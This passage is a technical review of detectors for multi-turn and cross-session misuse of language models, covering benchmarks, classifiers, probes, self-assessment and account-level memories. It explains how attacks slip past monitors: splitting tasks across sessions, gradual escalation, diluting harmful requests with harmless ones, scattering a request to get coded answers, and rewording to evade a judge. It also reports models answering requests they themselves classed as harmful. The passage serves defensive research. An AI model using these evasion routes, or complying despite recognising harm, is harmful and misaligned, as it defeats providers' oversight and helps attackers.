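Mishra and colleagues tested the framework on 1,200 synthetic sessions of eight user turns each, half attacks and half innocent sessions on similar topics. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent session. Guessing gives 0.5. The fixed weights reached 0.60. CRA-Net, a small recurrent network that takes the three variables and five other measurements at each turn, reached 0.99.

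Much of CRA-Net's success came from recognising the templates behind the synthetic sessions. When GPT-4o-mini reworded those templates, CRA-Net's AUROC fell to 0.83, while a version trained to ignore the type of attack stayed at 0.92. Neither version reliably detected types of attack missing from its training data. The original network, trained on two types and tested on the third, scored 0.45 on decomposition and 0.00 on the gradual gathering of sensitive facts, where it rated every innocent session as more suspicious than every attack. Those innocent sessions were about public figures such as Marie Curie and contained more recognisable names than the attacks, which had fictional targets.

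The network did better than these failures suggest on a test of 750 attacks, which Mishra and colleagues describe as human-written, and 222 ordinary chats of the same length. It generally ranked attacks above ordinary chats (AUROC 0.92), but at the alarm threshold carried over from the synthetic sessions, it caught only 21% of the attacks, with 2% false alarms. Qwen3Guard, a general safety classifier that read each full transcript and had no training on these data, reached an AUROC of 0.997.

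The framework defines *time-to-detect*, its measure of speed, in two conflicting ways. One counts the turns left before the attack begins, and the other counts those left before the session ends. CRA-Net's result of 1.83 turns uses the second definition, so its average alarm comes around the sixth of eight exchanges, by which time the model may already have given a harmful answer. Detection lead is more useful to a provider because it counts from the moment the harm occurs.

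### Networks that learn what to remember

A recurrent network can learn how quickly to forget. In DeepContext, the detector that Albrethsen and colleagues built, the network's summary of the session changes after each message as follows:

new summary = (1 − z) × old summary + z × proposed update

This is similar to the moving average in *DreamGuard*, except that the network recalculates z for each message and for each of the 2,048 numbers in the summary. In principle, the network can retain information about a refused request through an hour of unrelated work. The final classifier also receives the current message directly, so smoothing in the summary cannot hide a blatant request from it.

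DeepContext caught 83% of the 210 attacks in its test with a precision of 86%, which implies about 28 false alarms among the 800 innocent conversations, or 3.5%. On average, it raised the alarm after 4.24 turns. Qwen3Guard was faster in the same test, at 3.12 turns, but that speed means little because it caught just 36% of the attacks. Albrethsen and colleagues suggest that these were mostly the obvious ones.

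The DeepContext results are hard to check fully because part of the training data is private. Some test conversations also came from the same public collections as the training data, although the individual conversations were different.

Albrethsen and colleagues also found that more history can make a detector worse. They gave four language models either the whole conversation or only the last five turns. Three did worse with the whole conversation, and the fourth did equally well with both. Llama Guard 4, Meta's safety classifier, had an F1 of 0.51 with the last five turns and 0.42 with the whole conversation. The researchers attribute the decline to harmless early turns diluting the signs of attack. A detector with a short window avoids this but cannot detect an attack that unfolds over more turns than the window holds.

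The detector in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* handles dilution by processing each conversation in two stages. The first stage encodes each turn separately, producing a summary of the turn and a representation of each word or piece of a word. The second stage uses attention, a mechanism that learns how much weight to give each part of the input. It compares the turn summaries with one another and can also use particular words from any turn. This takes much less computation than comparing every word in a long conversation with every other word.

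The test set held 5,856 jailbreaks and 8,182 innocent conversations, averaging about nine turns:

| Detector | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full two-stage detector | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Comparison of turn summaries only | 90.8% | 5.1% |
| Plain average of the turn summaries | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |

The plain average missed about a quarter of the attacks. It used the same kind of first stage, so most of its shortfall must come from how it combined the turns. The version that only compared turn summaries caught nearly as many attacks as the full detector but raised almost twice as many false alarms, including on innocent step-by-step instruction. Being able to check the exact words seems to have helped most with those cases. Claude Opus 4.7 was a general-purpose model without this specialised training, and Anthropic has since released stronger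 models.

These figures don't measure how early the detector would raise an alarm, because it read each conversation up to the last user turn and gave one verdict. It also keeps only the latest 24 turns, so in a long agent session it could lose earlier refusals that it needs to interpret later requests.

### Testing history against the current turn

The replay experiment in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* gives the cleanest evidence on the value of history, because only the input changed between its two runs. The detector learns embeddings that place harmful and harmless text far apart, then divides each class into clusters and stores the centre of each cluster as a *prototype*. It classes a new input as harmful if the input is close enough to a harmful prototype relative to the nearest harmless one. Counting an alarm on any turn is equivalent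 to applying the highest-score rule to prefixes of the session.

| Input at each turn | Accuracy | False-positive rate | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current user turn alone | 77.23% | 51.22% | 6.34% |
| All user turns so far | 89.29% | 21.95% | 4.23% |

In numbers of conversations, history cut the false alarms from 168 to 72 and the missed attacks from 36 to 24.

Adding history seems to reduce false alarms more reliably than it reduces missed attacks. The experiment compared six saved versions of the detector. The earliest flagged every conversation, with or without history. In each of the other five, history reduced false alarms and raised accuracy by 9 to 13 percentage points, but it increased missed attacks in two of them. The figures in the table come from the final version, which also had the highest accuracy with history.

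The test used 896 conversations from one small public dataset. The dataset's attacks replace words using a cipher and spread the instructions over several turns, so a single turn may make little sense alone. Session history is therefore probably more useful here than against attacks in plain language. The test also replayed fixed conversations, so no attacker could adapt.

### A long security review

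Suppose a security engineer spends an afternoon with a coding agent, checking her employer's web application before release. She asks how the login system works, then has the agent list outdated components, look for weak settings and work out which of these weaknesses an intruder could use. When she asks for a program that proves one flaw is real, the agent refuses. She explains that the company owns the application, and the agent writes the program. She asks for two more, runs them against a test server and has the agent write a report.

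Every rule discussed so far could flag this session. The proof request alone might score above the threshold in a highest-score rule. A decaying sum would rise through the second half of the afternoon, and the log-odds would rise with each new flaw. In Mishra and colleagues' terms, the conversation drifts, sensitive details accumulate and the refusals weaken. An attacker who had found the same application on the internet could produce much the same record.

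The experiments suggest that detectors do poorly on sessions like this. In the prototype test, all 72 false alarms that remained when the detector used session history came from conversations that used harmful vocabulary for innocent purposes. The detector flagged 45% of those conversations and none of the plainly innocent ones. Drift can also be misleading. When Mishra and colleagues compared three-turn attacks with ordinary chats of the same length, their fixed-weight score had an AUROC of 0.08, far worse than chance, because people who moved between harmless topics drifted more than the attackers did. Albrethsen and colleagues found that DeepContext raised false alarms in complex sessions with software tools, where it seemed to confuse technical instructions with malicious code. None of these tests included a long, real security review.

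More turns may not solve the problem. Suppose that for every attack there are 10 legitimate security reviews and 990 ordinary innocent sessions, so the odds still start at 1 to 1,000. A suspicious turn is four times likelier in an attack than in an ordinary session, but just as likely in a review as in an attack. After n such turns, the odds of attack are

1 to (10 + 990/4ⁿ)

After five suspicious turns, the odds of an attack are about 1 to 11. More such turns cannot raise the odds above 1 to 10, because they rule out ordinary sessions but don't help distinguish an attacker from a reviewer. A detector that kept multiplying the odds by four at each turn would reach about 1,000 to 1 in favour of an attack after ten turns, when the true probability was still 9%.

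To get past that limit, the detector needs evidence that differs between reviewers and attackers, such as a record that the user's employer owns the system and has approved the test. If nine of the ten reviewers had this record and no attacker could obtain one, the provider could clear those nine sessions. After ten suspicious turns, a session without the record would then have about even odds of being an attack.

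## Which model judges the session, and at what cost

Every rule for adding up evidence needs a model to read the session and supply the scores. A provider has four main choices: a small classifier trained for the task, a general language model with written instructions, a reading of the internal activity of the *guarded model* (the one that answers the user), or the guarded model itself.

| Judge | What it reads | When it can give a verdict | Added computation |
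|---|---|---|---|
| Small trained classifier | The text of the request, the reply or both | Before or during the reply | One pass through a small model |
| General model with instructions | The text of the session, including tool calls | Usually after each message | A pass through a large model, plus any written reasoning |
| Reading of internal activity | Numbers the guarded model computes as it works | Before or during the reply | From almost none to an extra pass, depending on the method |
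| The guarded model itself | The session it has just processed | After each reply | A short instruction and a brief answer |

The judge has to run on all traffic, nearly all of which is innocent. If the judge needs a quarter as much computation as the guarded model, the provider's computing bill rises by about a quarter. Delay matters more with an agent than with a chatbot, because the agent may already have run a program or sent a file by the time the verdict arrives.

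### General models and trained classifiers

In early 2025, general models detected harmful prompts better than products built for the task. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, compared the two on BELLS, a benchmark of 990 plainly worded prompts and more than 5,000 disguised with jailbreak techniques. It gave the general models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, a simple instruction to classify each prompt as harmful or benign. The best of them beat all five specialised products on a score that gave half its weight to avoiding false alarms.

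Some of the products detected jailbreak templates rather than harmful requests. They flagged a template even when the request inside it was for a hot chocolate recipe, and often let through a plain question about making a bomb. The best of the five, NVIDIA's NeMo, was itself an OpenAI model with a more elaborate prompt.

BELLS used single prompts, and newer models have replaced all the general models it tested. On whole conversations, a trained detector can outperform a general model. The two-stage attention detector, for example, outperformed Claude Opus 4.7.

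Trained classifiers still pick up misleading shortcuts. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a small classifier that scores each token of a reply as the model produces it, so the provider can stop the reply once it turns harmful. A version trained on conventionally structured data mostly judged the prompt and ignored the reply, and it handled only 13.9% of matched pairs of safe and unsafe replies correctly. Labeling the training replies token by token, starting where each one became harmful, corrected this. The finished classifier reached an average F1 of 0.84 on six English benchmarks, up from 0.73, with 38% fewer false alarms.

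General models have similar difficulty with agents. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) had language models rate how suspicious synthetic agent runs were on a scale from 1 to 10. On decomposition attacks, a judge that read only the agent's current message reached an AUROC of 0.90, and one that read the whole conversation reached 0.96.

The wording of the instructions mattered far more for prompt injection. Asking the judge about the intent of the tasks gave an AUROC of 0.52, no better than guessing, while asking about the agent's current action gave 0.99. The innocent runs in this test also contained the planted instruction, so a judge looking for harmful content would find it in both kinds of run. The innocent runs differed only in that the agent ignored the instruction. On decomposition, switching to the question about actions lowered the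 AUROC by less than 0.01.

With most of the models tested, judges asked about the agent's actions still flagged 28–48% of the runs in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these as false alarms because the agent did nothing harmful. A provider looking for jailbreak attempts might want some of these runs flagged, since they can include failed attempts. Detecting harmful actions and detecting jailbreak attempts need separate labels, or a detector tuned for one will look worse at the other than it is.

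The judges' timing was also poor. Pramod and colleagues gave credit only if the first alarm came after the agent's first harmful commitment and before the attack was complete. On decomposition attacks, the best judge's first alarm fell within this window about half the time, at a threshold that let it flag up to 10% of innocent runs. Most mistimed alarms came too early, often during preparatory steps.

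Reading the whole conversation at every message is expensive. A session of 100 messages, each 200 tokens long, contains 20,000 tokens, but a judge that rereads everything after each message reads 200 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about a million. Storing the results of earlier reading avoids much of this repetition. Averaging several verdicts per message, as Pramod and colleagues did with five for most of their models, adds to the cost.

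### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's original Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, used one trained classifier to check the user's prompt and another to check the model's output. Anthropic generated training examples from a constitution, a written set of rules about permitted and forbidden content. The system increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of production queries.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor to that system, which blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The paper starts from a weakness in the original design, which let an attacker scatter a harmful request through a long, innocent-looking text and get an answer in coded language. The output classifier could not interpret the code because it had not read the request.

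An *exchange classifier* checks the prompt first, then checks the reply in batches as the model produces it, each time in the context of the conversation. It used 50% more compute than the older pair of classifiers because it ran a larger model over the output.

To cut that cost, Cunningham and colleagues built a *cascade*, in which a cheap classifier checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a more accurate, expensive classifier. Their first classifier cost about a third as much to run as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the cascade cost about 43% (1/3 + 1/10) as much as running the second classifier on everything. Newer models and other optimisations reduced the cost further.

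The first stage can raise many false alarms, because each one only leads to a second check. Missed attacks are more serious, because the second stage never checks them. If the first stage catches 95% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches about 90%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal test sets.

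The final version replaces the first classifier with an *activation probe*. As a language model processes each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

z = w · a + b

probability of harm = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The guarded model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

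One chemical name can cause a brief spike in the probe's score, z, so during training Cunningham and colleagues average z over 16 tokens and respond only to a sustained rise. In live use, they replace the 16-token average with an exponential moving average, which needs less memory.

The training labels cause another problem because each one covers a whole exchange, and a harmful answer may open with the same sentences as a harmless one. Ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring that opening as harmless whenever the answer later became harmful, and would push its estimate for the opening towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each position in proportion to eᶻ. A position with z = 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one with z = −3, so the probe learns mainly from the passages it scores as most likely to be harmful.

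In the finished system, the probe monitors every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's z plus 0.45 times the classifier's z. Paid testers attacked each version. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computation, relative to the older pair | High-risk vulnerabilities | Production queries refused |
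|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the finished system needs about a fortieth of the exchange classifier's computation, or about a twenty-ninth of the older pair's. The evidence on robustness is weaker because the counts are small. With one vulnerability found in 198,000 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 28 per million, above the 19 per million measured for the older pair. In about 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a single method that got all eight questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

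The 0.05% is the share of all queries refused in a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic ending on January 1, 2026. It includes any real attacks, so the false-positive rate can hardly have been higher, but the figure doesn't show how many refusals were mistaken. The new design accounts for little of the drop from the 0.38% reported in 2025, since the older pair refused only 0.073% when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it.

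The figure also doesn't describe Anthropic's current models. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and redirected to a less capable model. A provider can achieve a low refusal rate with better classifiers, then choose to accept a higher one when a model becomes dangerous enough.

### Gradients in long conversations

A probe uses the guarded model's internal computations as it processes the conversation, while a gradient-based detector measures how changes to the model's parameters would affect a particular reply. GradSafe, an earlier detector for single prompts, pairs the user's prompt with a compliant opening such as "Sure" and computes how a small change in each parameter would affect the likelihood of that opening. It then uses cosine similarity to compare this gradient with the average gradient for known harmful prompts. This requires an extra backward pass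 through the model but can be done before the model replies.

Sheta, Masoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, applied GradSafe to sliding windows of user turns and scored each conversation by its highest-scoring window. On Llama 3.1 8B, this separated 537 human-written jailbreak conversations from 183 synthetic innocent ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98. The AUROC fell to 0.76 against 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, and the threshold chosen on the synthetic conversations flagged more than 90% of the real ones.

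The synthetic conversations were shorter and tidier than the real ones, so the experiment does not show how much each difference contributed. But a provider that relied on the first result would have deployed an unusable detector.

This detector performed best on the real conversations when it used single turns, and its performance declined as the window grew. Sheta and colleagues attribute the decline to harmless turns pulling the gradient away from the harmful direction. Albrethsen and colleagues suspected the same dilution in text classifiers.

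The detector also failed on 149 successful attacks generated with Crescendo, the gradual escalation method. Scoring single turns gave an AUROC of 0.50, no better than guessing, and with longer windows the detector ranked the attacks below ordinary conversations. The user turns looked innocent and the detector never read the model's replies, so it missed the attacks even though nobody had designed them to avoid it. On a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, the detector was close to guessing even on the human-written attacks, and the full history worked better than short windows. A provider would therefore have to test the method again for each model it guards.

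### Claude's self-assessment

A provider can also have the guarded model assess its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this with Claude. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction to reflect on the conversation's safety. Claude then generates an assessment that the user does not see. It covers whether the user made a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm the request involved, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and it includes a one-sentence explanation.

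The method adds little computation because the conversation is already in the model's key-value cache, which stores intermediate results so the model doesn't have to process earlier text again. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports about ten output tokens and less than 2% more computation. A full assessment would barely fit in ten tokens, so most conversations presumably get only a brief all-clear. The comparable figures in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo's *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড* are about 24% for Anthropic's earlier system and up to 16% for OpenAI's safeguards.

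Anthropic trained Claude for the task in two stages, according to 凤凰网. Claude first learned to imitate assessments by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which had read the full safety rules. In this stage, only the assessment counted towards training, so Claude did not learn to imitate the harmful conversations. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct formatting and labels, and a priority score close to the stronger model's.

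On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so the true detection rate could be higher or lower. An innocent conversation that the stronger classifier wrongly flags counts as a miss if self-assessment doesn't flag it, and an attack that only self-assessment catches counts as a false alarm.

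Even if the 1% false-positive rate is accurate, it is too high for a person to act on every flag. With one attack per 1,000 innocent conversations, self-assessment would flag about 0.8 attacks and 10 innocent conversations, so about 7% of its flags would be correct. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic therefore groups the flags by organisation each night and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in a day to its safety team.

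The method's findings since June are better evidence. Zhang, Xia and colleagues report that it revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. In one case described by 凤凰网, it found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Such cases show that the method finds some misuse that the existing classifiers don't, but they can't show how much it misses.

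How well a session is judged depends heavily on the model. 凤凰网 reports that in a test of four model sizes, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, both at a 1% false-positive rate. Larger models also seem to generalise beyond their training examples. When Anthropic removed all fraud examples from the training data, Claude still caught at least 80% of fraud cases.

Self-assessment can also use evidence about authorisation. An administrator can add an entry to the instruction stating that the user is researching flaws in a particular system. Claude then stops flagging work on that system but still flags attacks on others. For the security engineer reviewing her employer's application, the entry would supply evidence that the conversation lacks. Its value depends on the administrator checking the claim, because an attacker would readily make the same one.

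BusinessToday's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes self-assessment as passive monitoring alongside separate real-time safeguards. Anthropic does not use it to block requests. According to 凤凰网, when Anthropic tested it as a live block, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54% because they saw what triggered a block and tried again. Attackers don't get that feedback from silent flags, but the assessment comes after the reply. In the invented case, Claude might recognise the purpose of the three routines only once the user had all the code.

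### When the judge and the guarded model make the same mistakes

A judge helps only if it catches attacks that get past the guarded model. Suppose 10% of attacks fool the guarded model, and the judge misses 20% of attacks overall. If their errors are unrelated, 2% of attacks get past both. But if the judge misses 70% of the attacks that fooled the guarded model, 7% get past both, even though the judge still catches 80% of attacks overall.

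Self-assessment is especially vulnerable to this problem. O'Shei (2026) objects in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* that a prompt which persuaded the model to comply may also distort its judgement of the exchange. The model still has the persuasive text in its context when it writes the assessment. An outside classifier would read much of the same text, but it has different parameters and no one has tried to persuade it to perform the task.

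A model may comply with a request that it recognises as harmful. BELLS also compared how models classified prompts with how they answered them. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two disagreed on about 30% of prompts, often because the model answered a question that it classified as harmful. Asking for a separate verdict can therefore identify harmful requests that the model would answer. The weak result for live blocking is harder to interpret. Attackers may have learned from each block, as 凤凰网 suggests, or Claude may also have misjudged the prompts that fooled it when it was asked to assess them.

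Cunningham and colleagues found that their judges were partly independent. Their probe's scores correlated less with those of the Haiku-based classifier than the scores of two outside classifiers did with each other. Combining the probe with the Haiku-based classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two outside classifiers. This is a little surprising because the probe depends on the guarded model's own activations. One possible reason is that a model has to decode a disguised request before it can answer, and the probe can detect that information even when the model goes on to comply. However, all these judges were trained on similar data based on the same constitution, so they may share any gap in its rules.

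Attacks that both self-assessment and the stronger classifier miss also distort the measurements, because they count as innocent conversations that the system correctly passed. Training can make such shared misses more likely, because a model that imitates a stronger one also learns its mistakes. More agreement between the two would raise the reported detection rate without catching any of the attacks that both miss.

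People can look for attacks that the judges missed by reviewing unflagged conversations, but this is slow. If there is one attack per 1,000 innocent conversations and a judge catches 80% of attacks, a reviewer would read about 5,000 unflagged conversations for each missed attack.

O'Shei recommends keeping fixed controls that the model cannot override. For example, a rule could block an agent from contacting any server outside an approved list, regardless of the judges' verdict on the session. In the invented case, this would stop the agent from testing the upload routine on an outside server, but the user could still copy the code and run it elsewhere.

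## Detecting misuse spread over several sessions

*Cross-session detection* means judging an account on evidence from more than one session. A detector that starts afresh with each session cannot do this, however good its judge is. Suppose the user in the invented case makes the four password requests on Monday, then asks for one of the three routines on each of the next three days, in a new session each day. The detector finds a failed attempt on Monday and an ordinary programming job on each of the other days, with nothing in the session to connect that job to the other requests.

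A detector that correctly groups all the requests for one task can block the task before the last request arrives, as Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. A detector that relies on user history can do this only if the provider can tie the requests to one account, so providers need other defences against attackers who use several identities.

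When an attacker splits a forbidden task into pieces (decomposition), the detector has to judge whether one account has collected enough of them. Each piece is weak evidence because innocent people ask for it too, but the combination can be strong evidence. Suppose, using invented figures, that a task needs four pieces and that one innocent account in 50 asks for any given piece during a term. If innocent people's reasons for asking were unrelated, only one innocent account in 6.25 million (50⁴) would ask for all four. Even if just one account in 100,000 belonged to an attacker, nearly all the accounts with the full set would be attackers' accounts. This calculation is weakest in assuming that the reasons are unrelated, because a job or a course can require all four pieces.

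Splitting a task over several sessions also gets more harmful help from the guarded model. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) asked agents built on nine models for the parts of a phishing kit and of an incendiary device, sending the same requests in one message, over several turns of one session, or each in a separate session. A run succeeded if it yielded at least half the items on a checklist. The success rate was 18.7% for one message, 26% for several turns and 37.4% for separate sessions, with 360 runs of each kind. But splitting made no meaningful difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.6 Sol supplied none of the listed parts of the incendiary device under any of the three methods.

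Activity in other sessions can tell a detector more than a longer conversation can. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that pools evidence across sessions and accounts. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. As a single conversation grew, the flagging rate rose at first but stopped rising after about 8,000 tokens.

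### Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses

A test of decomposition needs questions that a safe model refuses, because otherwise an attacker would have no reason to split them. For their 2025 benchmark, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, Brown and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite questions from WMDP, an existing multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, into more dangerous ones. They kept a question only if:

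- several strong models that were willing to answer it agreed on the answer;
- a safety-trained Claude model refused it;
- weaker open-weight models got it wrong in at least four of five attempts.

The last filter matters because an attacker gains little from a guarded model if a freely available one can already answer the question. Of 4,800 candidates, 4,042 passed the first filter and 1,227 the second, and 50 biology questions passed all three. The same process produced 15 cybersecurity questions.

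In the biology test, a weak model split each question into pieces, sent the pieces to a guarded model and combined the answers. With GPT-5 as the guarded model, this method got 51% of the questions right, compared with 19% for the best jailbreak. The weak model scored about 30% when it answered the pieces itself, so GPT-5 added about 20 percentage points.

### Why single requests are hard to classify

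Brown and colleagues then tested whether Llama Guard 3, a small safety classifier from Meta, could recognise the pieces one at a time. They labelled a piece harmful if it came from one of the refused questions, and harmless if it came from an original WMDP question, which models nearly always answer. They measured performance by AUROC, which here is the chance that a harmful piece scores higher than a harmless one.

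| Type of request | AUROC as released | AUROC after training on such requests |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of a decomposed question | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Jailbreak prompts | 0.71 | 0.89 |

Even after training, the classifier recognised pieces less well than jailbreak prompts. The training favoured the defender because it used a fifth of the requests from the same attacks that appeared in the test. Some of the remaining difficulty is probably unavoidable, because a piece's label depends on the question it came from. A piece that asks how a laboratory method works could come from a harmful or a harmless question, and its wording would not show which.

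The harmless requests in this test also covered hazardous subjects. The pieces would be easier to tell apart from everyday traffic, such as requests for recipes and cover letters.

### A window of recent requests and a buffer of suspicious ones

The next step was to classify users instead of requests. The simpler of the two account-level detectors, a *rolling window*, shows a judge the user's most recent requests from all sessions. Brown and colleagues assume that the window holds 30 requests. If half of a user's requests are harmful, about 15 of those 30 will be harmful and the detector works well, but if only one in 100 is harmful, the window will contain no harmful requests about three-quarters of the time.

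Their *buffer* selects requests by suspicion instead of date:

1. The trained version of Llama Guard scores each new request by itself.
2. If the score is among the account's 30 highest so far, the request enters the buffer and displaces the one with the lowest score.
3. A judge reads the whole buffer, from most to least suspicious, and labels the user harmful or harmless.
4. If the label is harmful, the provider refuses the user's later requests.

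A piece from January can therefore still be in the buffer in June. The method adds fairly little overhead because it stores few requests and makes one extra call to the judge.

| Judge | AUROC on single requests | AUROC on users, with the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, trained (8 billion parameters) | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The larger model was worse at judging single requests but much better at judging the buffer. Recognising what 30 different requests could achieve together seems to depend more on general ability than on training on individual requests. If so, current models should do better than both. However, the two columns measure different tasks, so the added history is not the only cause of the rise.

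### Dilution by harmless requests

*Dilution* means that harmful requests are rare among harmless ones in the same account. An attacker can cause it by deliberately adding harmless requests or just by also using the agent for ordinary work. A buffer tolerates more dilution than a window, but only if the pieces of an attack score higher than most harmless requests.

The AUROC of 0.76 gives a rough idea of its limits, since it means that a harmless request outscores a randomly chosen piece 24% of the time. In an account with 100 harmless requests, an average of 24 would rank above the piece, so it would have a fair chance of making the top 30. With 400, the average would be 96, and many pieces would miss the top 30. Everyday requests would displace fewer pieces, because the 0.76 comes from a comparison with questions on hazardous subjects.

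Brown and colleagues report precision at the threshold where each detector caught 90% of attacks:

| Share of harmful requests | Precision, single requests | Precision, buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 400 | 0.4% | 18.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |

The buffer's steady precision is less impressive than it looks, because the buffer column counts users while the single-request column counts requests, so only the latter's precision must fall as harmful requests become rarer. Even in the buffer's best result, more than four in five of the users it flagged were innocent. The paper lists this share of flagged users under "FPR", but a false positive rate is the share of innocent users who were flagged.

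The bottom row is also hard to interpret. Brown and colleagues describe histories of 10 to 400 requests, so a user who makes one harmful request in 1,000 would usually have none in their history. They acknowledge that dilution can still significantly raise false alarms for every classifier they tried.

### CSTM-Bench and a memory of 50 messages

A model with a large enough context window could read an account's whole history. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared that approach with carrying a small memory from session to session. The paper introduced a benchmark, CSTM-Bench, in April 2026. Each scenario contains messages from many sessions and the rules for one agent, such as a customer support assistant that must not reveal internal systems. The detector has to decide whether the sessions, taken together, break the rules.

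The benchmark has two versions, each with 26 attacks, 14 plainly innocent histories and 14 innocent histories that resemble attacks, such as a long run of harmless approvals followed by one more request for approval. In the original version, a judge that read one session at a time could catch every attack. For the second version, another model reworded the sessions this judge had flagged but kept concrete details such as file paths and web addresses. After the rewording, the judge would not flag any session in 12 of the 26 attacks.

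Azarafrooz tested three detectors, all with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. The memory held up to 50 messages, which a separate program ranked by how surprising they were.

| What the judge read | Attacks caught, original | Attacks caught, reworded | False alarms, plain histories | False alarms, look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
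| The full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| The 50-message memory | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The judge still missed attacks when it read the full logs, even though the longest log filled only 15% of the model's context window. In six of the reworded attacks, the judge flagged at least one session when it read that session alone, but passed the full log that contained it. Azarafrooz attributes these misses to dilution, which the memory reduced by removing most of the harmless messages.

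The memory helped less with attacks that no single session revealed. Of the 12 attacks hidden from the single-session judge, the memory detector caught six and the full-log detector caught five. Of the other 14, the memory detector caught 13 and the full-log detector caught eight. The memory's advantage therefore came mostly from preserving signs of attack that were visible in a single session. It was barely better than the full log for connecting sessions that each looked innocent, which is the main purpose of cross-session detection.

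Even the overall lead is uncertain because the test included only 26 attacks. The detector that caught 19 could plausibly have a true detection rate of 54% to 86%, and the one that caught 13 could have a rate of 32% to 68%. Azarafrooz describes the numbers as directional only. The memory detector's judge also had different instructions from the full-log judge, which may explain part of the difference. Several of the attacks involve prompt injection or colluding agents, so the totals do not measure how well the detectors catch jailbreak attempts by users.

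A small memory can also require more computation than its size suggests, because a provider can reuse earlier computation only up to the first place where the memory's order has changed. On average, 44% of the memory was reusable from one check to the next, so the judge had to process the rest again.

### Magnet and accumulated capabilities

Magnet, which Isak and Dressman proposed in August 2026, records the *capabilities* the agent has produced for a user. A capability is a usable product of one step in a larger task, such as a working login form or code that sends email. Experts decide in advance which capabilities each type of attack requires.

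After each session, a language model reads only the agent's side of the conversation and marks each listed capability as present (1) or absent (0). Magnet then combines the sessions with a logical OR, so the account's inventory has a 1 wherever any session had one. Suppose experts had listed four capabilities for the password program in the invented case:

| Session | File search | Database reading | Uploading | Combined program |
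|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wednesday | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Thursday | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Inventory | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Magnet flags an account when its inventory contains a chosen share of any list. With a threshold of 75%, it would flag this account on Thursday because the user has three of the four components, and a reviewer could see that reason. Asking for the same routine again would not raise the share. Monday's row is all zeros because the agent refused, so Magnet alone would miss the failed attempts.

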